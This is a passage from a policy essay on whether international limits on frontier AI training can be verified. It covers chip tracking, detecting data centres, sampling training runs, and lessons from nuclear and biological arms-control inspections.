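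Inspectors can also wrongly accuse a rival that is complying. If that ended one honest deal in five, joint restraint would be worth 2.6 instead of 3. The threshold at *d* = 0.9 would rise only from 13% to 16%, but the rule would be worth less to everyone. The model also assumes that the honest party can start racing again at once, so a treaty would need a clause that allows this.

### What inspectors could check

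Frontier models take thousands of specialised chips to train. These chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories, so most proposals for verification start with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, says inspectors must check that a country's declared uses of its chips are true and within the rules, and that it has no large undeclared uses.

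New chips are the easiest to count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

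They could also check that a chip stays where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Nobody uses this method to enforce export controls yet, but existing technology would allow it, and it reveals nothing about what the chip is doing. The paper presents export controls as a chance to test such methods before a wider agreement depends on them.

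Chips that have already left the factory are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think more research could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If inspectors track all new chips, though, they have to search for hidden older chips only once, when the agreement starts.

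Satellites can find the larger data centres. One with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that.

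Electricity records are a useful addition, but smelters, cryptocurrency mines and other businesses also draw a lot of power day and night. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published an estimate of how often this measure would give a false alarm.

Inspectors at a known data centre need to learn what its chips are computing without learning the owner's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this.

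1. Devices on the network cables record a short code for the data that passes between the chips. The code fixes what the data were without revealing them.
2. The two countries build and guard a neutral data centre together.
3. The owner sends the real data and program there. Computers check that they match the codes, test whether the work followed the rules, and report only the result.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method for the first step, which matters because neither country is likely to trust a processor that the other made.

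Inspectors could check a training run by repeating only part of it. Suppose they pick 50 short stretches at random and run them again. If the owner had falsified 5% of the run, the inspectors would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of picking at least one false stretch. If the owner had falsified only 1%, the chance would drop to about 40%, so sampling is much less likely to catch small falsifications.

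People can notice things that devices miss. A large secret project needs many staff, and any of them might talk to an inspector, a journalist or a foreign intelligence service. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each developer could also notice, for example, whether a company was using a new model for research during a compulsory waiting period. But a government might well see an evaluator from a rival country as a spy, so embedded evaluators suit domestic rules better than a treaty.

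### What is ready, and what may never be

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could within about five years if they made a serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Governments might be able to install monitoring devices outside the chips after several months of focused work. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because companies would have to design them and then replace the old hardware.

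Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful. They describe six largely independent ways to catch a violation. Three use technology, and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These last three need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Countries could probably evade the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

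If each of the six methods had only a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. At close to that rate, the honest party needs only 13% confidence. But a cheat will look for the weakest point. A device on a network cable cannot monitor a data centre that nobody has found, and the three methods that use people would together catch 66% of violations there. The honest party would then need about 34% confidence, before counting any ground it lost.

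Verification technology was still at an early stage in mid-2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, and another company's test in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results. Amodo builds these tools, so it has a reason to be optimistic, but a published record of failures would be useful to sceptics too.

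High limits on AI training are much easier to enforce than low ones, because a hidden site would take longer to exceed them. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a maximum for training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ computing operations. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them running at a third of that speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in three and a half days, 10²⁵ in five weeks and 10²⁷ in nine and a half years. Even 100 chips in a container would reach 10²⁴ within a year.

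The strictest limit is in the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty makes verification central because the parties would not trust each other, and it would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s. Monitoring at that scale is much closer to what OpenAI had in mind when it mentioned global surveillance.

Better algorithms make verification harder every year. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved each year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in ten years, and a treaty would have to lower its limit to keep up. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as algorithms improve. They also cannot rule out that a determined state could already hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding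 one at the top of that range would be difficult.

| What a rule might limit | Could inspectors check it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a company publishes a safety plan and admits auditors | Yes, now, under domestic law |
| Where newly made AI chips go | Probably now, with access to a few factories |
| Data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s | Mostly, unless a state hides them well |
| What known data centres compute | After a few years of serious work |
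| Use of a new model to build the next one | Partly, through evaluators and records, but small experiments would escape |
| Training on a few hundred chips | No reliable method |
| AI in weapons | Poorly, even after five years of work |

A developer can reasonably raise the verification objection against the last two rows of the table, but the objection gets weaker towards the top. Verification can show only that a developer kept a rule, and Baker and colleagues stress that choosing technical limits that actually make AI safer is a separate, unsolved problem.

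### Iraq, anthrax and the missing inspectors

This argument has already come up in arms control. Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found all the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site. The world learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

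The IAEA had been checking that declarations were true, but it had little means of finding what Iraq had left out. Baker and colleagues also distinguish between checking declarations and finding undeclared activity. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if inspectors monitored known data centres perfectly but never looked for others. In 1997, governments responded to the failure in Iraq with an additional agreement that gives the IAEA more information, access to undeclared places and the right to take environmental samples. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one as possible models for AI.

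Detecting a violation doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. In 1992, IAEA samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused further access, announced that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. So *d* in the formula has to cover both detecting a violation and responding to it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the convention, joined it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

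The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before there was any treaty, because it thought they added little to its nuclear weapons. The honest parties to the later treaty were alone in their restraint, which seems to support rejecting rules that cannot be verified. But for the United States, being cheated would do some harm without threatening its security. A sincere actor can therefore accept a rule that nobody can verify if the loss from being cheated is small. Developers who think a rival's lead in AI would be decisive have a stronger reason to reject such a rule than those who compare AI to ordinary technology.

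Countries later spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. The objections may have been right, but it offered no stronger system of inspections, and the convention still has no inspections.

### What the objection commits its user to

Inspections can make the rule more valuable than the race to a forced racer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to comply. The race is worth 1 to it, while the rule is worth 0.5 without inspections, 1.25 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and 1.85 if they catch nine in ten. A willing racer values the race at 3 and can get at most 3 from the rule, however good the inspectors are. Both kinds of racer can object that a rule cannot be verified, so a developer's actions on verification are better evidence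 of its sincerity than the objection.

**A developer that rejects a rule because it cannot be verified should help to pay for verification.** In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but they did not ratify the agreement until 1990. In 1988, while it was still unratified, each sent scientists to measure an explosion at the other's test site. AI developers could also test verification methods without waiting for a treaty. *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, asks the US government to support verification tools, but the companies own the data centres where engineers need to test them. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary pilot schemes at companies. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims they most want to check, which a developer could do in an afternoon.

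Governments could also start preparing to verify compliance. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington do this through its dialogue with Beijing. If the Trump administration worried mainly that China would cheat, verification would be an obvious item for the agenda. But Trump opposes global regulation of AI, and better inspections wouldn't answer that objection.

**A country or company that doubts limits can be verified should accept inspections first.** Inspections don't require anyone to slow down, so an honest party that accepts them does not risk slowing down alone. It can open its data centres, see how much the inspectors learn, and agree to limits later. It may still refuse because it fears for its secrets. That is a serious worry, and Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors can visit them safely.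 But a developer with that worry should say so instead of claiming that verification is impossible.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, as someone who sincerely objects that a rule cannot be verified would do. Mowshowitz complains that neither company has given them an employee's full access. This matters because if evaluators cannot see everything at a company that wants them there, its rivals will find it easier to argue that verification is impossible.

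A developer should support domestic rules that officials can already check. An American regulator knows who the frontier developers are and can demand documents, send auditors and protect whistleblowers, and courts can punish a company that lies. None of this requires new technology. A developer might fairly doubt that officials could enforce a limit on perplexity, but not that they could enforce a requirement to publish a safety plan or undergo an outside audit.

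When only part of a rule can be verified, the parties can still agree to that part, as the nuclear powers did in 1963. They could not agree on enough inspections to tell small underground tests from earthquakes, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests for later.

A company that would slow down if it could trust its rivals should make a conditional commitment to do so in advance. For the offer to mean much, the company has to name the rivals, the limit it would accept, the evidence of compliance it would need and what would release it from the deal. No frontier developer appears to have published an offer with all of these details.

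If people who demand verification don't say how much would be enough, their demand can go unmet forever. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls hearing in Washington that the United States would be comfortable slowing down once its lead over China was bigger. When she asked how big the lead would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. The same could happen with inspections, since no system will catch every violation and someone can always ask for a slightly better one. A more useful question is how likely detection would have to be for the speaker to accept the rule, given what they believe about the rival.

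The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several have not, so each can wait for the others. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, partly because opponents said that small tests would escape detection. An international network of monitoring stations has since detected all six of North Korea's tests, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton. The United States still has not ratified the treaty. Better monitoring should have changed the minds of opponents whose only objection was that cheating would go undetected, but it did not address the worry some also had about keeping American weapons reliable without tests.
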